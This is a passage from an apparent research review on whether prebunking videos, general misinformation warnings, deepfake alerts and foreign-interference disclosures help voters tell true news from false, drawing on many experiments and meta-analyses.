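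These null results are weaker evidence than the huge samples suggest. For privacy reasons, Twitter aimed the ads at only about 30% of the accounts on the researchers' lists and filled the remaining places with other users. Only about a quarter of the targeted users then counted as having seen the video. So at most about 7.5% of the accounts in the analysis had seen it, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones. If the video had made its viewers share a fifth fewer unreliable links, the rate for the whole group would have fallen from 0.47% to about 0.46%, a change the researchers could easily have missed. They concluded that they had mostly failed to deliver the treatment and couldn't say whether it works.

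They also showed that a researcher who chose the time period after seeing the data could have reported almost any conclusion, including success. When they compared tweets from before and after the ads over periods ranging from one hour to several days, the emotions that appeared to rise or fall varied with the period. A second statistical method sometimes reversed the direction of the effect.

Even a perfectly delivered video might not change sharing much. Roozenbeek and colleagues point out that it can only affect people who share misleading posts by mistake, and other research suggests that most people who share them do so out of partisanship or habit. These people must also watch the video, learn from it, and then meet a post that they would otherwise have shared before they forget the lesson. Suppose 1,000 people get an ad and 100 of them sometimes share misleading posts. If 20 of those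 do it by mistake, five of the 20 watch properly, and two of the five meet such a post in time, the ad can change what two people share. (These numbers are invented.)

Another obstacle is that people may learn a technique but not think of it when they need it. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that tested this in a simulated feed. Participants scrolled through some posts, watched the emotional-language video or an unrelated one, and carried on scrolling. When the feed contained real tweets, the video didn't reduce likes or shares of emotional ones. It also had no effect on sharing when the feed mixed invented examples of emotional manipulation with examples of other techniques. It reduced sharing only when all the manipulative posts in the feed were emotional, and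 the reduction was small (0.16 standard deviations).

The real tweets were a harsh test because many emotional tweets aren't manipulative, so someone who had understood the video could still like a friend's happy holiday post. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed 2,430 people in the United Kingdom real misinformation posts on a simulated platform. Inoculation reduced engagement with the posts and worked better than labelling them as false. People may apply the lesson when posts really are misleading, but the failure with mixed invented posts is harder to explain.

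Sharing is also an incomplete measure of whether a prebunk protects voters. Bots and three large accounts did much of the early spreading of the Talarico video, and a lesson about manipulation wouldn't have stopped them. But it might have helped the far larger number of people who saw the video and never shared it. Measuring that effect would require knowing what those people believed afterwards, and none of the campaigns collected that information.

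### How quickly the lesson fades

Maertens and colleagues followed people for about a month in experiments with 11,759 participants in total. They compared a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, a game in which players spread invented misinformation using six techniques, and a video about emotional language.

| Inoculation | Straight away | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
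| Text about one claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game about six techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | No clear effect |
| Video about one technique | 0.30 | – | 0.23 |

*Difference from the control group, in standard deviations. The three experiments used different tests, so the rows are not directly comparable.*

How much people remembered was the best predictor of how long the protection lasted, and their motivation to resist misinformation mattered less. The booster experiment also supports the importance of memory over threat, which McGuire's account had emphasised. About nine days after the first video, some participants saw a second one. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 standard deviations for people whose second video had reminded them how to spot emotional manipulation, 0.26 for people whose second video had only repeated that misinformation was a threat, and 0.23 for people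 who saw no second video. The margins of error overlap, so the advantage of the memory booster could be smaller than it looks.

The evidence on how long the video works is inconsistent. Maertens and colleagues say that the effects of videos lost significance within two weeks, although their own largest video experiment found an effect at 29 days. In the Twitter paper, Roozenbeek and colleagues cite research in which the effect of the emotional-language video decayed within 48 hours. The effect may have lasted longer in the month-long experiment because participants rated posts straight after the video, which Maertens and colleagues count as a kind of booster. People who see an ad on YouTube usually get no such test, so the shorter estimates may be more realistic for them.

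In the Instagram study, the gap between the two groups didn't shrink at all in five months, which is hard to reconcile with any of this. Because the ad lasted only 19 seconds, the likelier explanation seems to be that the groups contained different kinds of people, which would also produce a lasting gap. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest instead that a short message about a single technique is easy to remember.

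### How an alert differs from a training video

Someone who had watched all of these videos could still have believed the accusation against Talarico. An accusation of sexual assault is upsetting whether or not it is true, so emotional language would have been a poor clue. The European video about discrediting was the most relevant, since it covered false statements meant to damage a reputation. Viewers would still have needed an alert or a fact-check to learn that this accusation was false.

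Prebunking videos have an advantage over alerts because they don't have to mention anyone. The YouTube videos used humorous, fictional examples to avoid appearing partisan. An alert has to describe a current operation and usually its target, and Canadian officials learned in the Carney case how quickly people start arguing about which side a warning helps.

Most participants in these trials saw one video once, and those in the booster experiments got only one reminder in a month, whereas routine alerts would reach the same people many times. If memory matters as much as Maertens and colleagues think, alerts that explain how each fake works could act as boosters, while a weekly reminder that foreign actors are active would add little. Repeated alerts could also wear people out, but participants in these trials received too few messages for researchers to see when that would happen.

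## Do general warnings make people better judges of news or only more suspicious?

The YouTube and Instagram campaigns tested viewers only on manipulative headlines, so people who had simply become suspicious of every headline could have done well too. To distinguish better judgment from general suspicion, researchers also have to ask about true headlines. When they do, they often find that a warning lowered belief in both true and false news. This is a particular risk with general warnings, which tell people that misleading material is circulating but don't identify it.

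### Measuring discernment and suspicion

Researchers can separate better judgement from greater suspicion with signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports more aircraft may have got better at reading the screen, or may just be mistaking more static for aircraft. Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that someone who catches more fake stories could likewise have become more skilled or more sceptical.

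The calculation uses two numbers. H is the share of true items that people believe, and F is the share of false items they believe.

- Discernment is d′ = z(H) − z(F).
- Response bias is c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2. It measures the tendency to call items false whatever they are, so a higher number means more suspicion.

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

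Suppose people believe 60% of true items and 30% of false ones, and a warning then changes those figures in one of two ways.

| | True items believed (H) | False items believed (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Better discernment | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Only more suspicion | 50% | 22% | 0.77 | 0.39 |

When discernment improves, c rises along with d′ because people believe fewer items overall, so a rise in c isn't bad in itself. It indicates general suspicion when d′ stays the same, as in the last row. An organisation could advertise that result as an eight-point fall in belief in fake news, even though people had become no better at telling true from false.

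How much harm added suspicion does depends on how much of the news is true. If someone sees 950 true items and 50 false ones, better discernment prevents five false beliefs without preventing any true ones. More suspicion prevents four false beliefs (down from 15 to 11) but also prevents 95 true ones (down from 570 to 475). It is worthwhile only if a false belief does about 24 times as much harm as a missed truth. That might be so if the false belief is that a candidate assaulted a pupil and the missed truths are trivial. But Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023) that missing the truth can be the worse mistake. Someone who rejects good evidence about COVID-19 vaccines may do more damage than someone who believes that 5G towers cause the disease.

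People also seem slightly too suspicious already. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, summarise 67 papers covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. In 298 of 303 comparisons, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, usually by a lot. But in 203 of the comparisons, people made slightly more mistakes about true news than false news.

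### What happens to true headlines

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, tested a warning modelled on the advice Facebook had put at the top of its news feed. In May 2017 they showed about 2,500 Americans nine political headlines, three true and six false, and asked them to rate the accuracy of each from 1 to 4. About half the participants read the warning first.

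The warning lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points and in true headlines by 0.12 points. Both changes were small, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Still, one of the true headlines reported that Neil Gorsuch had joined the Supreme Court, which people had little reason to doubt.

Some participants also saw tags under particular false headlines, such as "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact". These tags reduced belief in the false headlines several times as much as the general warning did, and they didn't reduce belief in true ones. The published coefficients imply that, among people who saw the tags, the general warning didn't measurably reduce belief in true headlines either (−0.12 + 0.14 = 0.02). Perhaps people who can see which items are false have less reason to doubt the rest. This is one result among many comparisons, so it needs to be replicated before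 an agency relies on it.

Clayton and colleagues suggest two reasons why a warning might make people doubt true news too. It may make them think about misinformation, so that they trust everything on social media less. Or they may overcorrect, as in the "tainted truth" effect, where eyewitnesses warned about misinformation identify fewer of the things that really happened. In *Fake Claims of Fake News*, Freeze, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021) studied this effect when the warning is invalid, as in a false alarm.

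Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, found a similar problem in an experiment with 1,305 people, where warnings about the threat of misinformation could make people distrust authentic news. The experiment covered only two topics and left out the sources of the news, according to PsyPost's *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust*. Clayton's headlines had no sources either. Outside an experiment, seeing the name of a familiar newspaper might make people somewhat less suspicious of a true story.

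Stafford cites a broader test, conducted in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in autumn 2022 with 6,127 participants. Each person in the treatment groups saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. The researchers wrote two versions of each type of content, one similar to existing practice and one meant to do less harm. Participants then rated three true statements and two invented ones.

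- In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in the false statements. Three of those five also lowered belief in the true ones, and so did the sixth version, which taught people to look for bias.
- In Poland, only the two fact-checks clearly lowered belief in the false statements, while four versions lowered belief in the true ones.
- In Hong Kong, none had a clear effect on either. The participants there were younger, which might be part of the reason.

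Fact-checks worked best, and in the United States both versions improved discernment. Ordinary news coverage of misinformation did much worse. It lowered belief in false statements by 0.14 points on a four-point scale, but it also lowered belief in true ones by 0.13. If believing a false statement and doubting a true one are equally harmful, the coverage does more harm than good when more than about 53% of what people read is true. For the American fact-check that named the person behind the claim, the threshold is about 77%. The share of news that is true is probably well above both thresholds for most people, so by this measure both the coverage and that fact-check would do them more harm than good.

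When the researchers contacted the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. One general warning is therefore unlikely to have a lasting effect, good or bad.

### Real videos that people took for fakes

Warnings about deepfakes can lead people to doubt real evidence. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two experiments from 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched a video of an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. Some also saw a warning above the video that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said.

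The warning made viewers of the deepfake more inclined to think it was fake, by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. It had at least as large an effect on viewers of the real recording, at 0.73 points. People who weren't warned couldn't tell the two versions apart, and the warning made viewers more suspicious without making them better at telling which was real.

The second experiment used a real clip of Mitt Romney, the Republican politician, promising in 2002 to protect "a woman's right to choose". The researchers analysed answers from 1,925 participants, all of whom knew his party, so the clip might well have surprised them. Among those who saw no warning, 24% agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 35% of those who saw one. The warning also left people less well informed about Romney's record, reducing the share who said he had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage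 points.

The warning appeared directly above the video, though, so viewers could reasonably have taken it as a hint about that video. A general notice read days earlier would probably have a weaker effect. Ternovski and colleagues also limit their conclusion to alarming messages and don't rule out that other ways of informing people would work better.

There is some evidence that information and training help people recognise deepfakes. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports a study in which both written information and interactive games improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. Other research that Ternovski and colleagues cite found that some kinds of training help a little, but that the benefit depends on people's digital literacy, political knowledge and party, and on the deepfake itself. The warning in Ternovski's experiments gave no advice on how to recognise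 a deepfake, so people could respond to it only by becoming more or less suspicious.

### The liar's dividend

A politician caught on video can falsely claim that the video is fake. Researchers call the benefit from such a lie the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* that, across several studies, politicians and other public figures could gain support by falsely claiming that scandals about them were fake.

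General warnings could make this lie easier to believe, because they let the politician support it with the true claim that deepfakes exist and many people can't recognise them. In the Romney experiment, about a third of the people who saw the warning thought the real clip was fake, even without a denial. A politician's denial might persuade more people. But Schiff's finding comes from separate research on what politicians gain from their own denials, and it doesn't show that an official warning increases that gain.

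People sometimes dismiss real videos even when the person in them hasn't encouraged it. In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that his video conceding the election was a deepfake, although he had posted it himself. In Pennsylvania, police accused a woman of faking a video of high school cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

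A warning may also make people more suspicious of some news than of other news. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) treats people's readiness to accept news that fits their views as a third factor, separate from discernment and overall suspicion. A warning could leave the average level of suspicion almost unchanged while giving each party's supporters an excuse to reject bad news about their own candidate. Clayton's experiment found no sign of this, since the general warning had about the same effect on people who approved of Trump and people who didn't. But its false headlines were mostly obscure, so participants had less at stake than they would in a real scandal.

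Alerts about particular fakes might make it slightly harder for a politician to dismiss a real video as a deepfake. If an agency publishes a list of the fakes it has found, reporters can ask why the video isn't on it. The politician can reply that the agency doesn't find every fake, and would often be right. The agency would be more helpful if it also said when it had examined a suspicious video and found no sign of manipulation.

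### Satisfaction with democracy

Warnings might also make people cynical about more than headlines. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, tested whether warnings change what people think of democracy. In May 2022 they assigned 1,790 Americans to read an alarming article about disinformation, a balanced article, or nothing. The two articles cited the same studies of the danger, but the balanced one added research showing that disinformation reaches few people and persuades fewer.

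| Outcome, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Alarming article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation is a big problem | +0.17 | −0.81 |
| Satisfaction with US democracy | −0.19 | No effect |
| Support for restricting online speech | +0.19 | No effect |
| Support for democracy as a system | No effect | No effect |
| Accepting election results | No effect | No effect |

*Differences from people who read nothing.*

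The alarming article made people slightly less satisfied with how democracy was working and slightly more willing to restrict speech, but didn't turn them against democracy itself. Both effects only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.041 and p = 0.040), and the researchers tested six such outcomes for each article, so one could easily be a fluke.

The balanced article reduced fear of disinformation by 0.81 points but did not change satisfaction with democracy. If that fear causes dissatisfaction, readers should have become noticeably more satisfied. Perhaps something else in the alarming article, such as its tone, made its readers less satisfied. Fear was already very high among people who had read nothing, averaging 5.6 out of 7, which left little room for another article to raise it.

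It is still reasonable for an agency to include in each alert an estimate of how many people the operation has reached, because readers may otherwise imagine a much larger audience.

### The argument over inoculation

Inoculation adds an example and a refutation to a warning, but critics argue that it too can simply make people suspicious. The dispute began with two online games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, players act as a fake-news producer and try to gain followers using six manipulation techniques. People have played it more than a million times.

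Studies of the games generally found that players rated fake news as less reliable after playing. Some of these studies also collected ratings of true news but left them out of the main analysis or the paper. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data from five papers with two measures that need fewer assumptions than d′ and c. The first shows how well someone separates true news from false, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score. The second shows how far someone leans towards belief or disbelief, from −1 for believing everything to 1 for believing nothing.

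| Group | People | Discernment, before and after | Suspicion, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News* players online | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News* group in an experiment | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Its control group | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!* group in an experiment | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Its control group | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

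In both experiments, suspicion rose much more among players than in the control groups, but discernment improved by only about 0.01 more. The *Go Viral!* control group's discernment improved almost as much as the players' did, so most of the players' gain probably came from taking the test twice.

The 13,564 online players got slightly better at telling true from false, but there was no control group, and they rated only five items, two of them true. With so few items, the result depends heavily on which true ones are chosen. If the true items are so obvious that even a very suspicious person believes them, suspicion lowers belief only in the fake items, which looks like better discernment. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that neither game improved discernment when the true and fake items were comparable.

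Four other research teams later repeated one of the original *Bad News* experiments with more true tweets. In all four experiments, the game reduced belief in true tweets as much, or almost as much, as in false ones.

The developers of modern inoculation replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that games and videos consistently improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. But another meta-analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call items false but no better at telling which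 ones were. It did find improved discernment after three to four weeks, though people were still more suspicious.

Chance alone can't explain such complete disagreement between two analyses of this size, so the choice of experiments must matter. Stafford points out that all 33 experiments in the favourable analysis came from one extended research group. If they shared a flaw, the combined result would have it too. For example, their fake items might have contained unrealistically clear signs of manipulation, which people could learn to spot without getting better at judging ordinary news. Stafford has no evidence of such a flaw, and the analysis made him more inclined to think that inoculation works.

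He also counts the experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong as independent evidence against inoculation. That seems mistaken, because those experiments tested fact-checks, literacy tips and news coverage. The four repetitions of the *Bad News* experiment are much more relevant, because they tested the game itself and didn't depend on its developers' choice of true items.

Inoculation probably helps people recognise items that resemble its examples, but it is much less certain to help them judge the mix of true and false news they actually see. The evidence that the game *Bad News* increases suspicion is fairly strong. Pfänder and Altay, who were preparing a meta-analysis, concluded in June 2025 that it wasn't yet clear whether such measures help people tell true news from false or just make them more sceptical.

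### Can a warning protect belief in true news?

Telling people that most news is reliable hasn't consistently solved this problem. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's balanced article avoided the harm to satisfaction with democracy, but they didn't test belief in headlines. Van der Meer and colleagues added media literacy messages that put the threat in proportion, but these didn't straightforwardly prevent the spillover to authentic news. *Striking the balance between fake and real* tested warnings that contrasted misinformation with the abundance of honest information. These warnings had no direct effect on discernment overall, and the results depended on how much people already trusted the media.

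The gentler versions in the three-country study did no better than existing practice either. One told people that misinformation isn't widespread, and another taught them to look for bias as well as falsehood. But more than a third of the participants failed a check on whether they had noticed what the posts said, so the messages may have been too subtle. The first also gave no figures. A figure such as "about one in a hundred of the stories you see" (an invented example) might have made more of an impression than a general reassurance.

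Facebook's "Tips to spot false news", released in 2017, produced more encouraging results in research covered by Nieman Lab's *The little things — pop-ups, notifications, warnings — work to fight fake news* (2020). According to the research paper's title, as listed by Pfänder and Altay, the intervention increased discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India. Clayton's warning imitated the same tips and lowered belief in true headlines. The two findings are compatible because people can become more suspicious of all news and still get better at telling true from false, as in the "better discernment" row of the worked example, where c also rises.

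Practice with feedback seems more promising than reassurance, because it shows people what true news looks like. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, by Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, started from the criticism of the games and found that adding feedback exercises improved discernment. *An inductive learning intervention to improve news veracity discernment* (2026) left out the lesson about manipulation. Participants sorted headlines into true and false and immediately learned whether they were right. In the first of three experiments, with 214 people, this improved discernment significantly, though a Bayesian analysis found the evidence weak.

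*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* found that paying people for correct answers also improved their discernment without making them more suspicious. Governments won't pay voters to read the news carefully, but the result suggests that people have some ability they don't bother to use, and that a warning might do more good if it gave them a reason to check a story and an easy way to do it.

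An agency could publish true stories alongside fakes, as the feedback exercises do. A weekly bulletin might describe two fake videos and one real video that people had wrongly called fake, and explain how investigators told them apart. None of these studies tested such a bulletin, and the agency would have to choose its true examples carefully to avoid seeming to vouch for one party's news.

### When the warnings keep coming

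Like the prebunking trials, the general-warning experiments mostly tested a single exposure. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the small effects they found to accumulate, since people hear about disinformation continually and from many sources. They cite an American panel study in which people who thought they had encountered more misinformation were later more cynical about politics. This fits their prediction, but the study measured how much misinformation people thought they had seen, not how many warnings they had received, and growing distrust of politics might have other causes.

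In the American follow-up in the three-country study, however, the suspicion had gone within a week. If the effect of each warning fades that quickly, suspicion might not build up at all. But weekly alerts would each arrive just as the effect of the previous one was wearing off, which could keep people a little more suspicious for a whole campaign. Ternovski and colleagues say that more coverage of deepfakes could make people still more sceptical of real videos, but that repeated contact with actual deepfakes might reduce the backlash.

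A government could find out by randomly assigning volunteers to receive weekly alerts, monthly alerts or none, and testing all of them on true and false news every few weeks. The researchers would need far more true items than the two or three that many of these studies used. They should also include real scandals about politicians from each party, because general suspicion would do voters the most harm if it led them to disbelieve those.

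## What does a warning about one particular fake or campaign achieve?

An alert names a particular fake or campaign, so it resembles the tags on individual headlines that worked better than a general warning in Clayton's experiment. In newer experiments on deepfakes and election rumours, specific messages also helped. But many people still use a video as evidence after they accept that it is fake.

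### Knowing that a video is fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes three experiments with videos of false confessions. In the first two, a fictional local official appears to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. Some viewers first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

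Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty). The midpoint was "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fake. The second experiment also included a real recording, so the researchers could see what happens when a warning is wrong.

| What people saw | Average guilt rating | Share who judged him guilty because of the video |
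|---|---|---|
| Control video | −0.29 | 10% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 87% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47% |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 90% |
| Real video, false warning that it was a deepfake | 1.29 | 66% |

Compared with the control group, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with one, so a little over a third of the effect remained. That fraction is very rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people, but the other experiments had similar results. In the third, an AI-generated vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, and the share of participants who judged her guilty because of the video was 88% without the warning and 56% with it.

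Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain this. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on what Carter said in it to conclude that he was guilty.

The fictional setting might explain part of this result. Participants knew only what they learned about Carter in the experiment, and a story in which an official is introduced and then confesses could lead people to assume he did it. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. Voters usually know more about a real candidate, and a good alert would add to what they know.

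*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, by Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), is closer to the Talarico case because its deepfake shows an accuser. Clark and Lewandowsky also worked on this study, so it isn't fully independent. In two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the United Kingdom, participants read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a fake podcast clip in which a woman says she recognised a local politician at the wheel. A warning that the clip was a deepfake and that its content was probably false reduced belief in his guilt, but people who read the warning still believed it more strongly than people who never saw the clip did.

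The researchers then tried to discredit the woman with a voiceover that described her as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the voiceover removed only about half of the video's effect. Attacking the person in the video would also be a bad idea in practice, since Storm-1516 used the likeness of a real man who had accused nobody.

Spearing and colleagues offer an explanation that is more useful to an issuer. A warning that removes the accusation leaves the hit-and-run unexplained, and people may fill the gap with the only name they have. If so, an alert should say what did happen as well as what didn't, including who made the video and why, if the issuer knows. The Talarico video involved no crime to explain. It only raised the question of why a former pupil would say such a thing, which the real man's denial answered. Nobody has tested whether explaining what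 happened removes the rest of the effect.

A mistaken alert can also lead people to discount real evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the deepfake warning on the real bribery video, the share who judged Carter guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. The same mistake made no significant difference in the vegan experiment, where people seem to have relied more on what they saw than on the warning. Of the 30 who correctly thought the influencer's video was fake after reading the warning, only six gave the warning as a reason, while 24 pointed to something in the video. That is not encouraging for alerts, because better fakes will have fewer visible flaws.

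A warning may correct people's belief in a fake video without repairing the candidate's reputation. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* describes a study in the United States and the Netherlands in which fact-checks made people less likely to think the footage was real but didn't reverse the harm to the politicians' reputations. Most of that harm faded within a week. This is fairly reassuring when a fake appears a month before an election, but many Texans were already voting when the Talarico video spread.

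### Labels that mention only AI

Some proposed rules would require a label that identifies content as AI-generated but doesn't indicate whether it is true. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such labels in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label attributing the argument to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and some saw no label.

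The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. Clark and Lewandowsky cite similar results for political messages tailored to the reader and for moral advice from a language model.

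The participants' response seems reasonable, since an argument for paying athletes is no weaker because a machine wrote it. It also means that "AI-generated" is a poor summary for an alert. An honest campaign can use AI to write a leaflet, and Storm-1516 could hire an actor to make a false accusation without AI. Readers need to know that the accusation is false, or that the person posting it isn't who they claim to be.

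### Rebutting election rumours in advance

Researchers have also tested prebunks about particular election claims, such as the claim that dead people vote in large numbers. These messages correct a rumour without exposing an operation, so they cover only part of what an alert would contain. But the experiments are much larger than the deepfake studies, and in some of them researchers followed people for weeks.

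Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) report three experiments in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*. The first two compared two ways of answering claims of election fraud. One was to quote people speaking against their own side's interest, such as Republican judges and officials who rejected Donald Trump's claims, or allies of Jair Bolsonaro who accepted his defeat in Brazil. The other was to prebunk, which meant warning people that they might meet false claims and then explaining how officials keep elections secure.

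In the United States, just before the 2022 midterms, 71.8% of the control group said that Joe Biden had definitely or probably been the rightful winner in 2020. The prebunk raised this share to 75.4% and the Republican sources raised it to 76.1%. Among Republicans, the share rose from 32.5% in the control group to 38.5% with the prebunk and 43.8% with the Republican sources. By December the effects of the Republican sources were no longer detectable, but people who had read the prebunk still thought fraud was less common than the control group did.

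In Brazil, the prebunk raised the share of people who were confident in the 2022 election from 56.6% to 63.4%. It also made people better at recognising both true and false statements about voting procedures, which general warnings often fail to do.

In the third experiment, some participants read the security information by itself and others read it after a warning about misinformation. The information significantly improved five of six measures of election confidence and beliefs about fraud when read by itself, but none when read after the warning. Belief in false statements fell either way, from 19.5% in the control group to 10.6% without the warning and 12.3% with it. Among Republicans, the warning weakened that effect. Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, said in the Lucy Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections* that in a polarised setting, people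 told they might be misled "can become more skeptical of the message itself".

These results don't show that warnings are useless. The two versions differed significantly on only one of the six measures, and the participants didn't read any misinformation afterward, so the warning had nothing to protect them from. Still, the facts worked on their own and the warning didn't work better, so an alert should probably open with what is true.

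In August 2024, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues assigned 4,293 American voters to one of five rumours for *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024). Half read a prebunk written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest read an article about remote work. Everyone then read a lightly shortened version of a real article from the right-wing site Breitbart that promoted the rumour.

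The prebunk mainly kept the article from persuading people. Average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a ten-point scale in the control group, but fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among people who had read the prebunk. The prebunk helped most against the most persuasive articles. The article about outdated voter rolls raised belief by about a point in the control group and by 0.05 points in the prebunk group. An article about late-counted votes did not persuade readers, and the prebunk against it had no effect. An agency with limited bulletin space could take this as a reason to leave out unconvincing fakes.

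The team repeated the exercise with 5,432 voters in the last days before the 2024 election, this time with OpenAI's GPT-4o and mostly through a chatbot (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*).

| Effect of the prebunk, on a scale from 0 to 10 | August 2024 | Just before the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumour, straight away | About −0.5 | −0.32 |
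| Belief in the rumour, at the follow-up | Smaller, still significant | −0.20 |
| Confidence in the national election, straight away | +0.19 | +0.16 |
| Confidence in the national election, at the follow-up | Not significant | +0.08 (not significant) |

In both experiments, people remembered for at least a week or so that the rumour was doubtful, but their extra confidence in the election didn't last. The second experiment's follow-up came after election day, when Republicans had just won and suddenly trusted the count much more. That would have hidden a small effect, but it can't explain the fading in the August experiment. However, *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports lasting gains, so the fading may depend on the message.

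Linegar's first team found no sign that prebunks written entirely by AI worked less well than those written with human help. This is the more practical finding, because it means an agency could draft an answer to a new rumour in minutes. The agency would still need the facts. The researchers took theirs from a "Rumor vs. Reality" page run by the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but that page has since gone offline.

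### Saying that a foreign state is behind it

Labels on state media are the simplest disclosure of foreign involvement. Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation*, found that a label on videos from the Russian channel RT could reduce the videos' effect, but only when it was too prominent to miss. Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck (2021), in *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation*, tested something closer to an alert by marking posts from pseudonymous accounts as the work of a foreign government. This made people less likely to believe and share the posts.

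Disclosure can also change what people think of the election. Tomz and Weeks (2020), in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, found that Americans were more likely to condemn foreign involvement, and to lose faith in democracy, when it helped the other party. In 2018 they asked 2,948 adults to imagine the 2024 presidential election. In some versions China, Turkey or Pakistan backed the winning candidate, and in others the country stayed out.

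*What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections* (Tomz and Weeks, 2019) found a large partisan gap in reactions to interference. Democrats' trust in the result and faith in democracy fell by 22 to 45 percentage points when a foreign country endorsed the Republican or threatened consequences if he lost, but their trust barely moved when it did the same for the Democrat. Republicans reacted in much the same way with the parties reversed. Lies, money and hacking did more damage than endorsements, and the partisan gap remained.

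These figures probably exaggerate the effect of an alert. The participants read that the favoured candidate had won, so they could easily suppose that the help had worked. An alert comes before the result and may concern a video that few people saw. The comparison was also with an election free of interference, which an agency deciding whether to issue an alert can't choose because the operation already exists. Even without an alert, voters may hear of it later from the losing side.

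*Russian meddling in U.S. elections* (Ross, Vaccari and Chadwick, 2022) is a closer test because it told people about a real operation. In the experiment, 916 American social media users read news reports about the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. Some reports expressed certainty that it had influenced the public, and others expressed doubt.

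The reports didn't significantly change how much people thought the agency had influenced Americans in general. But the reports' degree of certainty did affect how much people thought it had influenced Republicans and Democrats. These beliefs were linked to confidence in the 2016 and 2020 elections and to satisfaction with democracy. This link is weaker evidence, because the researchers could randomly assign the news reports but not the beliefs. Still, it suggests that an alert should clearly separate "this network posted 500 videos" from "this network changed votes", because while voting is under way, nobody can usually know whether it did.

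### A fake that officials announced in advance

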